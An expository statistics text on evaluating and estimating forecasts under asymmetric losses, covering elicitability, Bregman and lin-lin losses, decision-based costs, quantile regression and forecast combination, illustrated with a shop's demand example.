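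A quantity is called elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent loss, and some quantities have none. The variance, for example, is not elicitable. If demand is certain to be 90, or certain to be 110, the variance is 0, so a strictly consistent loss would make 0 the best report in both cases. Then 0 would also be the best report when 90 and 110 are equally likely, because the expected loss of any report is the average of its losses in the two certain cases. But the variance is then 100. Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the outcomes in one tail, is not elicitable either.

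The variance becomes elicitable if the mean is known. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) uses the standard assumption that the conditional mean is zero, so that the variance is simply the mean of the squared outcome and any Bregman loss will do. Forecasters of financial volatility often choose one called QLIKE:

L(f, y) = y/f - log(y/f) - 1

According to Patton, this is the only Bregman loss that depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. It is asymmetric in the opposite direction to his exponential example. If the outcome is 100, the loss is 0.31 for a forecast of 50 and 0.07 for a forecast of 150.

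Consistency is the reason Gneiting advises telling forecasters either the loss function or the target. Someone who names the mean as the target can score the forecasts with any Bregman loss, and a perfect forecaster will give the same answer under all of them. Fissler and Ziegel say that people who know the costs of errors should use those costs as the loss, and that naming a target is for people who don't know the costs and want the loss only for ranking.

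### When every forecast is imperfect

Patton accepts only the first half of Gneiting's advice. Forecasters rarely know the true mean, and switching from one Bregman loss to another can reverse the ranking of two wrong forecasts.

Suppose one supplier forecasts that the shop's demand will be 94 and another forecasts 105, when the mean is 100. The expected squared errors are 136 and 125, so 105 is the better forecast. Under exponential Bregman loss with lambda = 0.1, the expected losses on the scale of the earlier table are 0.77 and 0.82, so 94 is better. The ranking can change like this only if the two forecasts lie on opposite sides of the mean. If both are too high or both too low, the closer one has the lower expected loss under every strictly consistent loss, a property that Fissler and Ziegel call order-sensitivity.

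In practice, forecasters issue many forecasts and the user compares average losses. Patton proves that all Bregman losses then rank two forecasters in the same way if three conditions hold:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Neither forecaster's model contains estimation error.
- Both models are correctly specified, so that each forecast is the true mean given that forecaster's information.

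Patton shows in a 2017 draft that, under the last two conditions, the expected loss is E[B(y)] - E[B(f)]. Extra information makes forecasts vary more around the same average, which raises E[B(f)] for every convex B. The better-informed forecaster therefore has a lower expected loss under every Bregman loss.

Patton's main example is an outcome that depends on its own five previous values, known as an AR(5) process:

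y(t) = 1 + 0.8y(t-1) + 0.3y(t-2) - 0.5y(t-3) + 0.2y(t-4) + 0.1y(t-5) + shock

The shock is normal with variance 1. He first compares models that use one, two and five past values, each with the best coefficients for its information. Models that use more past values have lower average loss for every lambda, as the theorem implies. He then estimates the models with two and five past values from the latest 36 observations. The larger model is correctly specified but has three more coefficients to estimate. In 10,000 simulated periods, it has the lower average loss when lambda is close to zero, where exponential Bregman loss approaches squared error. When lambda is above about 0.4 or below about -0.4, the smaller model has the lower average loss, even though it is misspecified.

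Misspecification can have the same effect even when neither forecast involves estimation. For the same process, repeating the last value beats averaging the last two when lambda is near zero, but loses to it when lambda is further from zero.

The third condition that can fail is nested information. In Patton's example, one forecaster can foresee a frequent small shock, which is +1 or -1 with equal probability. The other can foresee a rare crisis, which has a 5 per cent chance of occurring and lowers the outcome by 5. Both use their information perfectly. Under squared error, the crisis forecaster does better, with a mean squared error of 2.00 against 2.19. A negative lambda also favours the crisis forecaster, because it gives more weight to errors at low values, where crises occur. Once lambda exceeds about 0.1, the other forecaster does better.

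Patton also compared real forecasts of American consumer price inflation one year ahead, using 136 quarters from 1982 to 2016. He took the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the forecasts of households in the University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers. The professionals had a slightly lower average squared error. They also did better under exponential Bregman loss when lambda was below 0.5, but the households did better when it was above 0.5.

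Both groups forecast inflation of 3.16 per cent on average, when actual inflation averaged 2.76, so a difference in average bias cannot explain the switch. But the highest professional forecast was 8.1 per cent, compared with 6.9 for households, and inflation itself peaked at 6.3. A large lambda gives heavy weight to errors at high values, so a few high forecasts probably determined the ranking. None of the differences in average loss was statistically significant for any lambda, so these data do not show which group forecasts better, even for a user who has chosen one loss function.

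Losses that score a full distribution instead of a point forecast can also be asymmetric. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied losses for which the true distribution is always the best report. Two of the most common penalize errors in variance differently. If the true distribution is normal and the forecasts have the right mean, expected logarithmic loss is lower for a forecast with twice the true variance than for one with half of it, while expected continuous ranked probability loss is lower for the forecast with half.

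Most of the losses they studied are the same whether a distribution is too high or too low by a given amount. This matters when a user turns the distribution into a point forecast. If the shop received a demand distribution that was ten units too low, it would order 96.7 units, at an expected cost of 20.1. If the distribution was ten units too high, it would order 116.7, at an expected cost of 17.5. The shop should prefer the second distribution, but the continuous ranked probability loss is the same for both.

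Patton concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should announce the single loss function that will be used to evaluate it, and choose one that is consistent for the target. This is good advice for a user like the shop, which knows its costs, but it is harder to follow for a public forecast of inflation, whose users have many different costs. In that case, one can use a method that Patton credits to Werner Ehm and colleagues (2016) to check whether one forecaster beats another under every consistent loss function. Some rankings may pass this check, since one individual professional forecaster in Patton's data beat another under all the Bregman losses he tried.

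## Where do unequal costs come from, and do they depend only on the error?

So far the shop's costs of 3 and 1 have been given. To find such numbers, a forecaster has to look at the decision the forecast is used for. *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) recounts the two examples of such decisions that Granger gave in 1969. In one, a bank chooses a computer to handle its current accounts. If it over-predicts its business, it buys too large a machine, and if it under-predicts, the machine cannot handle all the accounts. In the other, a bank sets the price of a company's new shares. If the price is too high, the bank may have to buy the shares itself, and if it is too low, the company raises less money.

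In each case an error costs something because it leads to a worse decision than perfect foresight would have allowed. The difference between the results of those two decisions can serve as the loss function.

### From payoffs to losses

Let U(y, q) be the user's payoff from taking action q when the outcome is y. Write q(f) for the action that would be best if the outcome were certain to be f. A user who treats the forecast f as exact will take that action, but the best action in hindsight is q(y). The loss is the payoff forgone:

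L(f, y) = U(y, q(y)) - U(y, q(f))

In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, Granger and Machina (2006) study loss functions built this way. By construction, the loss is zero when the forecast is exact and never negative.

Suppose that the shop buys each unit for 1 and sells it for 4, and that unsold units are worthless at the end of the week. It therefore makes a profit of 3 on each unit sold and a loss of 1 on each unit left over. If it knew demand in advance, it would order exactly y units and earn 3y. If it orders f units instead, there are two cases:

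- When demand exceeds the order, the shop earns 3f and forgoes 3y - 3f = 3(y - f).
- When demand falls short, it earns 3y - (f - y) and forgoes f - y.

This is lin-lin loss with costs of 3 and 1, so the best order is again the 0.75 quantile, 106.7 units. With perfect foresight, the shop would earn 300 a week on average. It earns 284.0 if it orders the mean and 287.3 if it orders 106.7. Ordering 106.7 units instead of the mean cuts the expected loss by a fifth but raises expected profit by only about 1 per cent.

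The cost of 3 is easy to overlook, because the shop's accounts record what it paid for unsold stock but not the sales it missed. A manager who estimates the costs of errors from the accounts will order too little.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) assigns one cost to each unit of unmet demand and another to each unit left over. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) traces the problem to a banking application by Francis Edgeworth. A bank gives up interest if it holds too much cash and may be unable to pay its depositors if it holds too little. Edgeworth read *The mathematical theory of banking* to the British Association in September 1886, and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* printed it in March 1888.

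Arrow, Harris and Marschak gave the general treatment in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951). They began with a firm that knows its future demand, then made demand random with a known distribution, first in a static model and then in a dynamic one. They derived the best maximum stock and reorder point from the demand distribution, the cost of placing an order and the penalty for running out. According to *Operational Research*, the quantile formula also applies when unsold stock can be kept for later. The cost of storage then replaces the loss on an unsold unit, the cost of making a customer wait replaces the lost profit, and the relevant demand is the total during the wait for a delivery.

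### An investor who needs only the sign

Other decisions lead to losses that do not depend on the error alone. Skouras (1998), in *Risk Neutral Forecasting*, considers an investor who divides money between cash and one risky asset, and who cares only about the expected profit. If the investor cannot borrow or bet on a fall, the best action is to invest everything when the return will be positive and nothing when it will be negative. As a fraction of the investor's money, the loss is therefore

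L(f, y) = |y| if the forecast and the return have opposite signs, and 0 if they have the same sign.

If the return turns out to be 10 per cent, forecasts of 1 and 30 per cent both cost nothing, since either would have led the investor to buy. A forecast of -1 per cent, an error of 11 percentage points, costs the investor the 10 per cent return. But a forecast of 1 per cent when the return is 12 per cent has the same error and costs nothing, so no function C(e) of the error alone can describe these costs.

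Skouras proves that a forecast is optimal for this investor if and only if it leads to the same decision as the conditional mean, so any forecast with the same sign as the mean is optimal. The result also holds when the investor can borrow or bet on a fall within fixed limits, because this only multiplies the loss by a constant.

One might expect the investor to want the forecast that is most often right about the direction. In Skouras's counterexample, the return is 10 per cent with probability 0.2 and -0.1 per cent with probability 0.8. A negative forecast gets the sign right four times out of five, but the mean return is 1.92 per cent, so the investor should buy. In general, let G be the average size of a gain and D the average size of a fall. The investor should buy if

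probability of a fall < G/(G + D)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.99. The ratio has the same form as the shop's a/(a + b), but it changes with the expected sizes of gains and falls.

### When error-only loss is justified

Granger and Machina characterise the link between the form of a payoff and the form of the loss that it produces. To see what error-only loss requires, label each action by the outcome it would suit best, so that U(y, f) is the payoff from preparing for f when y occurs. Let V(y) be the payoff with perfect foresight. The loss is V(y) - U(y, f), and it equals C(y - f) exactly when

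U(y, f) = V(y) - C(y - f)

The payoff may vary with the outcome in any way, but being unprepared by a given amount must cost the same whatever the outcome is. The shop meets this condition, with V(y) = 3y.

A small change to the shop's circumstances would make the cost depend on more than the error. Suppose a neighbouring shop will supply missing units at a cost to the first shop of 1 each, but has none to spare when demand exceeds 110. Each missing unit then costs 1 if demand is 110 or less and 3 if it is higher. With a standard deviation of 10, the best forecast is 90.6 when mean demand is 90, 104.1 when it is 100, and 126.7 when it is 120. The shift from the mean grows from 0.6 to 6.7 units although the standard deviation stays the same, so neither Granger's constant nor a fixed multiple of the standard deviation would work. Granger and Machina propose a class of "location-dependent" losses,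 which they regard as more realistic than squared error.

Squared error needs a still more special payoff, in which C is a multiple of e². A farmer has such a payoff if he chooses output q before knowing the price y and his total cost is q²/2. He earns yq - q²/2, so the best output for a known price is q = y, and acting on a forecast f loses him (y - f)²/2 in profit. But if his total cost is q³/3, the best output is the square root of the price, and a small error e costs him about e²/(4√y). The same small error then costs about five times as much at a price of 4 as at a price of 100.

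Granger and Machina reject a common defence of squared error, that any smooth loss is roughly quadratic near zero. The farmer's second cost function illustrates one difficulty. Its loss is roughly quadratic near zero at each price, but the coefficient depends on the price, whereas squared error has the same coefficient at every price. The shop's loss has a corner at zero, so no quadratic approximates it even for small errors.

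### When one number leads to the right action

The farmer can act on the mean price under either cost function because profit is linear in the price, so expected profit depends on the price distribution only through its mean. Bregman losses also come from this linearity. For a fixed output, profit is a straight line in the price y, and the best attainable profit V(y) is a convex curve that touches this line at the price for which that output is best. The profit forgone is the vertical gap between the curve and the line, which is how the previous section constructed a Bregman loss. Skouras's investor is a limiting case in which V has one corner and is otherwise straight, so the mean is an optimal forecast for the investor but not the only one.

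*Coherence is not enough* (2026) gives a general condition for the mean to be sufficient, which requires that switching between any two distributions with the same mean changes every action's expected loss by the same amount. The shop's problem does not meet this condition, because its best order changes with the standard deviation even when mean demand stays at 100.

A single number can still be enough for the shop, provided it is the right one. The expected loss from a forecast is

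E[L(f, y)] = E[V(y)] - E[U(y, q(f))]

The forecast does not affect the first term, so the f that minimises expected loss also maximises expected payoff over actions of the form q(f). If the best action under uncertainty is one of these, the user would take the same action with the point forecast as with the full distribution.

This condition fails when the best action under uncertainty would never be the best in hindsight. One example is an investor who again cannot borrow or bet on a fall, and who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a standard way to represent risk aversion. If a share is equally likely to gain 50 per cent or lose 40, they should invest a quarter of their wealth in it. If it is equally likely to gain 15 per cent or lose 5, they should invest everything, although the mean return is 5 per cent in both cases. An investor who treats a point forecast of the return as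 exact will invest everything if it is positive and nothing if it is negative, so no point forecast would lead them to invest a quarter. Skouras observes that investors in general need the whole distribution, with risk-neutral investors an important exception.

### The case for issuing the whole distribution

Most forecasts have more than one user. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses the shop's demand forecast for a similar product, but a missing unit costs the pharmacy 19 times as much as a surplus unit. It needs the 0.95 quantile, 116.4. Ordering the shop's 106.7 instead would raise its expected cost from 20.6 to 36.6. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) argues that a forecast has too many uses for anyone to match it to one loss function.

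Granger therefore favours estimating the complete predictive distribution, which also serves users who need forecasts of transformed quantities, such as the logarithm of demand. His 1999 paper includes a theorem that, for any loss function, the average loss of forecasts derived from the true distribution is no higher than that of forecasts derived from an approximation. This follows directly because the forecast derived from the true distribution minimises expected loss by definition. Granger admits that the theorem does not show how large the benefit is.

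He also points out that a separate distribution for each future date may not be enough. If the shop has to decide how many extra staff to hire for the second week, its costs depend on the change in demand between the weeks, so it needs the joint distribution of both weeks' demand.

The same argument applies to forecasts of events. Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, propose judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker. Clements illustrates their approach with a council that must decide whether to grit the roads before a possible frost. Suppose that gritting saves a net 9 if there is a frost and wastes 1 if there is not. The council should grit when the forecast probability p of frost satisfies

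9p > 1 - p, or p > 0.1

A council that would save only 1 should grit when the probability of frost exceeds 0.5. If the forecast probability is 0.3, only the first council should grit, and a plain forecast of "no frost" would mislead it. The first council can value a series of probability forecasts by adding 9 for each night it gritted and there was a frost, subtracting 1 for each night it gritted needlessly, and dividing the total by the number of nights.

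Meteorologists often use the Kuipers score, which is the share of frosts that were forecast minus the share of frost-free nights with a false alarm. Clements reports a later result by Granger and Pesaran that this score is proportional to the forecasts' economic value in some circumstances, such as when the payoffs stay the same and the council's threshold equals the long-run frequency of frost. For the first council, that would mean frost on one night in ten.

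Rules for scoring whole distributions are similarly linked to decisions. A proper scoring rule is a loss under which reporting the true distribution is always optimal. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates a result known since Savage's work in 1971. If a user acts on a forecast distribution, the payoff they forgo is a proper scoring rule, and every proper scoring rule arises from some decision in this way. Choosing a scoring rule for distributions therefore means choosing a set of costs, perhaps unknowingly.

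The main reply is that a forecaster with one known user does not need the full distribution. The shop needs only the 0.75 quantile, which a forecaster can estimate directly. Granger's theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns the true distribution, which nobody knows. A model that gets the distribution's shape badly wrong may give a worse 0.75 quantile than a method designed to estimate only that quantile.

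But the user's costs have to stay the same. If the supplier raises the price from 1 to 2 and the shop still sells at 4, the profit on a sale and the loss on an unsold unit are both 2, and the best order falls to the median. The old forecast of 106.7 does not reveal where the median is. Costs may also be unknown to the forecaster from the start; Clements quotes Granger's remark that "real-world cost functions are rarely available". (Econometricians have tried to infer them from published forecasts.)

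Even when the costs are known and fixed, a constraint can make point forecasts insufficient for a decision. Suppose that the shop sells two products, each with mean demand 100 and costs of 3 per unit short and 1 per unit left over, but with standard deviations of 5 and 20. Its best point forecasts are 103.4 and 113.5, a total of 216.9 units, but its shelves hold only 210. The best orders are then 102 and 108, which make the risk of running out equal for the two products. The two point forecasts alone do not show how to divide the cut, because that depends on how quickly the risk of a shortage rises as each order falls. *Coherence is not enough* warns against substituting an adjusted point forecast for the decision itself.

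### Is the average cost the right criterion?

All these results come from minimising the expected loss. *Median predictive cost of error with an asymmetric cost function* (1989) instead proposes minimising the median cost, which the forecaster has an even chance of exceeding.

For the shop, the cost of a forecast f is at most c when demand lies between f - c and f + c/3, an interval of length 4c/3. To minimise the median cost, the shop needs the shortest interval that contains half the probability. For normal demand, this interval is centred on the mean and runs from 93.3 to 106.7, a length of 13.5 units. Setting 4c/3 equal to 13.5 gives a median cost of 10.1 and a forecast of 93.3 + 10.1, or about 103.4. A forecast of 106.7 has a higher median cost, 10.6, but a lower expected cost, 12.7 compared with 13.5.

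The 1989 paper finds that, for a Gaussian process, the solution is the predictive mean plus a simple adjustment, and is far easier to compute than the solution based on expected cost. In the example, the interval is always centred on the mean and 1.35 standard deviations long, so the forecaster only has to find two equally costly errors that far apart, one on each side of zero, and doesn't need to average over the distribution.

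The median cost exists even when the expected cost is infinite, which happens under linex loss when demand follows a Student-t distribution. With lambda = 0.1, five degrees of freedom and the shop's mean and standard deviation, the forecast with the lowest median cost is 100.5.

The drawback of this robustness is that the median ignores how bad the worse half of the outcomes are. For normal demand and the same linex loss, minimising the median cost shifts the prediction by only 0.7 units, compared with 5 when minimising the expected cost. Someone who chose linex because large shortages are disastrous would lose most of the protection they wanted from it.

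The median is also a poor guide for decisions that recur. Over a year of independent weeks, the shop's total cost will be close to 52 times the weekly average, which is about 661 with a forecast of 106.7 and 701 with 103.4. The forecast of 103.4 has the lower median cost each week but will probably cost more over the year. This argument is weaker for a single large decision, but a user who fears a bad result can instead adjust the payoffs to reflect that fear, as the investor with logarithmic utility does.

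Diebold and Shin (2014), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Divergence from Zero*, try to avoid choosing a loss function. They compare the cumulative distribution of a forecaster's errors with that of a perfect forecaster, which jumps from 0 to 1 at an error of zero. The area between the two curves equals the expected absolute error. They conclude that their approach points to the primacy of absolute error and its generalisations. For the shop, the area to the left of zero is the expected surplus, and the area to the right is the expected shortage. To account for unequal costs, the shop would have to give the right-hand area three times the weight of the left, which amounts to using lin-lin loss again.

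## Should a model be estimated with the loss that will judge it?

Most of the calculations so far assume the shop knows its demand distribution. In practice, it has only past sales to estimate from. Suppose demand in five comparable weeks was 88, 95, 101, 107 and 119.

The shop could use two-step estimation, which estimates the distribution of demand first and then derives the forecast from it. If the shop assumes that demand is normal and estimates the mean as 102 and the standard deviation as 10.6, the lin-lin formula gives a forecast of 102 + 0.674 × 10.6, or 109.1. Alternatively, the shop could use direct estimation and choose the forecast that would have cost it least over the five weeks. At 3 per missing unit and 1 per surplus unit, a forecast of 101 would have cost 91 in total, 107 would have cost 73 and 119 would have cost 85. No other number would have cost less than 107, so the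 direct estimate is 107.

Granger's 1969 proposal lies between the two, because it keeps the least-squares model and uses the forecaster's own costs only to choose the constant. Dumitrescu and Hansen (2013), in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective*, also credit him with the more general idea that, given enough data, a model should be estimated and judged by the same criterion. Weiss and Andersen (1984), in *Estimating time series models using the relevant forecast evaluation criterion*, applied this idea to ARIMA models, which forecast a series from its own past values and past errors. They concluded that the estimation method can greatly affect the forecasts.

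Weiss (1996), in *Estimating Time Series Models Using the Relevant Cost Function*, noted that the optimal forecast may depend on the whole conditional distribution, which forecasters seldom know. He therefore used the cost function to approximate the optimal forecast, select a model and estimate its parameters. He illustrated the methods on 15 American macroeconomic series and in a small simulation.

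Evidence from other applications is mixed. According to Dumitrescu and Hansen, a study of option pricing favoured using the same loss for estimation and evaluation, but a study of the RiskMetrics method of forecasting volatility found no systematic gain from doing so.

### Quantile regression and asymmetric least squares

Direct estimation also works when the forecast depends on predictors. With one predictor x, the forecast is f = β0 + β1x, and the forecaster chooses the two coefficients that minimise the total cost of the past errors. For lin-lin loss, the total is

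a × (sum of the shortages) + b × (sum of the surpluses)

This is quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. It estimates the conditional quantile at level a/(a + b) as a linear function of x. With costs a = 3 and b = 1, about three-quarters of the past outcomes lie on or below the fitted line.

For quad-quad loss, the total is

a × (sum of the squared shortages) + b × (sum of the squared surpluses)

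Whitney Newey and James Powell called this method asymmetric least squares in 1987, and it estimates the conditional expectile at the same level. A computer can solve it by repeated weighted least squares, giving weight a to outcomes above the current line and b to those below, fitting a new line, and repeating until the weights stop changing. For the five weeks, the result is 106.9, with shortages totaling 12.2 units and surpluses totaling 36.7, three times as much.

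If demand in the busiest week had been 150 instead of 119, the quantile estimate would still be 107, but the expectile estimate would rise to 120.1. The quantile estimate depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, so one extreme week has little effect on it, but it also leaves out information about how far away the outcomes are.

Quantile regression and asymmetric least squares can both account for changes in variance without a separate variance model. In the festival example, where the standard deviation is 5 in quiet weeks and 20 in festival weeks, let x be 1 in a festival week and 0 otherwise. With plenty of data, least squares gives x a coefficient of zero, because the festival doesn't change mean demand. Quantile regression at level 0.75 gives a constant of 103.4 and a coefficient of 10.1, so its forecasts are the optimal ones, 103.4 for quiet weeks and 113.5 for festival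 weeks. Asymmetric least squares gives a constant of 102.2 and a coefficient of 6.5.

Linex loss has a direct solution when there are no predictors:

f = (1/lambda) × log[average of exp(lambda y)]

With lambda = 0.1, the five weeks give a forecast of 107.6. The week with demand of 119 accounts for 62 per cent of the average inside the logarithm, so the forecast depends heavily on that one week.

### The advantage of a correct distribution

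Hansen and Dumitrescu (2020) prove in *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* that, when the forecaster knows the form of the distribution and the sample is large, estimating its parameters by maximum likelihood gives better forecasts under lin-lin loss than minimising that loss directly. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and the forecaster then computes the optimal forecast from them.

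Their result holds for a wide class of losses because the expected loss is approximately a parabola near the optimal forecast. A small error in the estimated forecast therefore increases the expected loss in proportion to the square of that error. Averaged over the samples that the forecaster might have drawn, this increase is proportional to the variance of the estimate. The parabola is the same for both methods, so the one with the lower variance has the lower expected loss on average. The Cramér-Rao bound implies that no well-behaved alternative has a lower large-sample variance than maximum likelihood.

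The figures in the table come from large-sample formulas applied to the shop's normal demand. The second and third columns give the standard error of the estimated forecast, in units of demand, after 100 weeks. The last column gives the number of weeks that direct estimation needs to match two-step estimation from 100 weeks.

| Loss | Two-step | Direct | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quad-quad, 3 to 1 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 102 |
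| Linex, lambda = 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 115 |
| Lin-lin, 3 to 1 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 151 |
| Lin-lin, 19 to 1 | 1.53 | 2.11 | 190 |
| Lin-lin, 99 to 1 | 1.93 | 3.73 | 376 |
| Linex, lambda = 0.2 | 1.73 | 3.66 | 447 |

Direct estimation is almost as precise as two-step estimation under mild quad-quad loss, but much less precise when costs are very unequal, because the forecast then depends on rare events. When the cost ratio is 99 to 1, the shop needs the 0.99 quantile, which demand exceeds in only one week in 100 on average. Under linex loss with lambda = 0.2, half of the expected value of exp(lambda y) comes from weeks with demand above 120, which are about 2 per cent of all weeks. Two-step estimation assumes that demand is normally distributed, so it can use ordinary weeks to estimate the probability of these rare ones.

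For the shop's own 3-to-1 costs, the choice matters little. After 100 weeks, estimation error raises the expected weekly cost of 12.7 by about 0.08 under two-step estimation and by about 0.12 under direct estimation.

Hansen and Dumitrescu checked their theory for linex loss with 500,000 simulated samples of normal data. Their asymmetry values of 1 and 2 correspond to lambda = 0.1 and 0.2 for the shop, where the standard deviation is 10. With lambda = 0.1, estimation error caused 0.88 times as much loss under the two-step method as under the direct method for 1,000 observations, and 0.90 times as much for 100. With lambda = 0.2, the ratios were 0.35 and 0.56. The two-step method's advantage was therefore smaller than the large-sample ratio of 0.22 suggests, but still considerable. With 100 observations, the direct forecast was also too low by an average of 0.6 units on the shop's scale, because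 a typical sample contains too few extreme weeks.

A forecaster can also build outside knowledge into the distribution. If the shop knows the standard deviation and has to estimate only the mean, the large-sample loss from estimation falls by a third when lambda = 0.1. Knowing the standard deviation does not improve the direct linex estimate.

However, the advantage depends on the distribution. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) shows that minimising lin-lin loss is the same as maximising the likelihood when errors follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and a different exponential tail on each side. For such errors, the direct quantile estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate. The paper similarly matches quad-quad loss to a normal curve with two different halves, and linex loss to a distribution used for extreme values.

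### When the distribution is wrong

If two-step estimation assumes the wrong distribution, the parameter estimates may no longer be the most precise available. More seriously, the formula that turns them into a forecast is wrong, and no amount of data corrects it. For the gamma-based demand with a long upper tail, the forecast from the normal linex formula converges to 105.0 as the sample grows, but the optimal forecast is 107.7.

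Dumitrescu and Hansen simulated a severe case in which the forecaster wrongly assumed a normal distribution for an outcome with a variance of about 47 and a long lower tail. With lambda = 0.1, the two-step forecast settled about 0.4 above the optimum, while the direct forecast kept improving as data accumulated. The two-step forecast's loss from estimation rose from 1.5 times that of the direct forecast with 100 observations to 6.4 times with 1,000 and 5,663 times with a million. With lambda = 0.01, where linex is close to squared error, the two methods were practically equal for 100 and 1,000 observations.

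A simple distribution that is roughly right therefore tends to do better than direct estimation in small samples and worse in large ones. With the shop's 3-to-1 lin-lin costs and the same gamma-based demand, the normal formula leads to a forecast of 106.7 in the long run, while the best forecast is 105.5. This error adds only about 0.07 to a weekly cost of 13.7. The direct estimate has no such long-run error but varies more from sample to sample. According to the large-sample formulas, the two methods are equally good with about 50 weeks of data, when each adds roughly 2 per cent to the lowest possible cost.

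Passing a normality test is weak evidence that two-step estimation is better than direct estimation. Hansen and Dumitrescu simulated slight departures from normality and applied the Jarque-Bera test, which checks for skewness and unusual tails. For the equivalent of lambda = 0.1, their formulas imply that the two methods are about equally good at a departure that the test detects in only 19 per cent of samples of 1,000. A departure of that size would make the shop's forecast from the normal formula wrong by only about 0.15 units. When the departure is large enough for the test to detect it in 87 per cent of samples, the two-step method loses about twice as much from estimation as the direct one.

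But direct estimation can also fail when tails are long. For the gamma-based demand and lambda = 0.1, exp(lambda y) has a finite mean but infinite variance, so its sample average converges slowly and the usual standard errors do not apply. The shop could instead fit a distribution that allows for skewness, which would correct most of the error in the normal formula and still use all the data.

Forecasters face a similar choice when they look several periods ahead. They can fit a model for the next period and apply it repeatedly (the iterated method), or relate today's value to the outcome several periods later (the direct method). If the model is correct and its errors are normal, the iterated method amounts to two-step estimation. Dumitrescu and Hansen simulated a series that keeps 0.8 of its deviation from the mean from one period to the next. Under squared error, the iterated method's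 loss from estimation was 0.94 times that of the direct method two periods ahead, 0.83 times at four and 0.67 times at twelve. In a December 2013 draft, Hansen and Dumitrescu added linex loss and found that asymmetry increases the advantage of iterating, so the model has to be further from the truth before the direct method can do as well.

In the 2020 version's application to volatility forecasts, direct forecasts did better when the underlying model was misspecified. With a more flexible model, the likelihood approach did better, especially under asymmetric loss. So improving the model can be an alternative to abandoning two-step estimation.

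### Choosing predictors and models

The loss also affects which predictors are useful. A manager who selects predictors by squared error will drop the festival calendar, because it does not help forecast mean demand. Under lin-lin or linex loss, the calendar lowers the shop's average cost, because the best shift from the mean forecast is larger in festival weeks.

Christoffersen and Diebold included a recursive framework for selecting models by the relevant loss in their 1996 article, alongside their piecewise-linear approximation. The forecaster fits each candidate model to the data up to some date, computes its optimal forecast for the next period, records the loss once the outcome is known, and repeats this for each following period. The forecaster then selects the model with the lowest average loss. Since each forecast uses only earlier data, a complicated model gains no advantage from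 fitting noise in that data. But when the losses from over-prediction and under-prediction are very unequal, a few large errors can determine which model is selected, just as they can dominate a direct estimate.

Demetrescu and Hacioglu Hoke (2018), in *Predictive regressions under asymmetric loss*, applied the direct approach to a large monthly data set for the US economy. They condensed the series into a few factors, added a measure of volatility as a predictor, and chose the coefficients that minimised the average loss in the sample. To select predictors, they used an information criterion adapted to the same loss, with a penalty for each extra coefficient. They then compared forecasts for periods not used in estimation. Estimating under the relevant loss was effective, and the volatility measure and the adapted criterion improved the forecasts significantly. This suggests that a forecaster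 who changes only the estimation method, while keeping predictors chosen for squared error, misses part of the gain.

The penalty has to suit the loss because overfitting adds more to the expected loss as asymmetry grows. On Hansen and Dumitrescu's scale, directly estimating a single constant from normal data causes an expected loss of 0.5 under squared error, 0.86 under linex loss with the equivalent of lambda = 0.1, and 6.7 with the equivalent of lambda = 0.2. At 0.2, a penalty designed for squared error would allow too many predictors into the model.

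*Testing the Predictive Ability of Possibly Persistent Variables under Asymmetric Loss* (Demetrescu and Roling, 2025) examines tests of a single predictor under losses that raise the error to a power and weight the two sides differently, a family that includes lin-lin and quad-quad. Standard tests work for predictors that return quickly to their usual level, but can go wrong for those that drift slowly and whose surprises are related to surprises in the outcome, as is common among financial variables.

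### Combining forecasts under unequal costs

Instead of choosing one model, a forecaster can combine several. Suppose that two suppliers forecast the shop's demand as f and g, and the shop wants a combination w0 + w1 f + w2 g with fixed weights. Granger proposed choosing the weights that minimise the total past cost, which is direct estimation again, with the two forecasts as predictors. With e for the error of the combined forecast, the first-order conditions are

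sum of C'(e) = 0, sum of f C'(e) = 0, sum of g C'(e) = 0

For lin-lin loss, this is quantile regression of demand on the two forecasts. The first condition makes surpluses about three times as frequent as shortages. The other two remove any linear relation between the slope of the loss and either forecast, so the shop can't lower its past cost by giving f a little more weight, for example. Granger points out that these conditions are much weaker than full optimality, which would rule out any relation between the slope and anything the forecaster knew.

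Graham Elliott and Allan Timmermann showed in 2004 that the costs affect only the constant w0, not the weights, if the loss depends on the error alone and the outcome and forecasts have a joint normal distribution or another from the elliptical family. The combined error then has the same shape whatever the weights, and only its mean and spread change, so the argument that justified Granger's constant shift applies again. In this case, the shop should use the weights that minimise the variance of the error and then choose the constant to suit its costs.

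For example, suppose that the two suppliers make independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 20, and that the weights must add up to 1. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 8.9. The constant is 6.0 under 3-to-1 lin-lin loss, 3.9 under 3-to-1 quad-quad loss and 4.0 under linex loss with lambda = 0.1.

Skewed errors change this. Suppose both suppliers' errors have a standard deviation of 10. The first supplier's errors follow the centred gamma distribution, so it occasionally forecasts far too low. The second's follow the mirror image, so it occasionally forecasts far too high. Under squared error the best weights are equal. Under linex loss with lambda = 0.1 they are 0.38 on the first supplier and 0.62 on the second, because this loss penalises large under-predictions more heavily. Equal weights would raise the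 expected loss by about 6 per cent, even with the best constant.

This helps to explain another of Elliott and Timmermann's findings, which van Eijk and Ghosh report. Under squared error, a simple average of forecasts may perform better than a combination with estimated weights, because estimating the weights adds error. When the loss is asymmetric and the errors are skewed, the combination with estimated weights can perform better.

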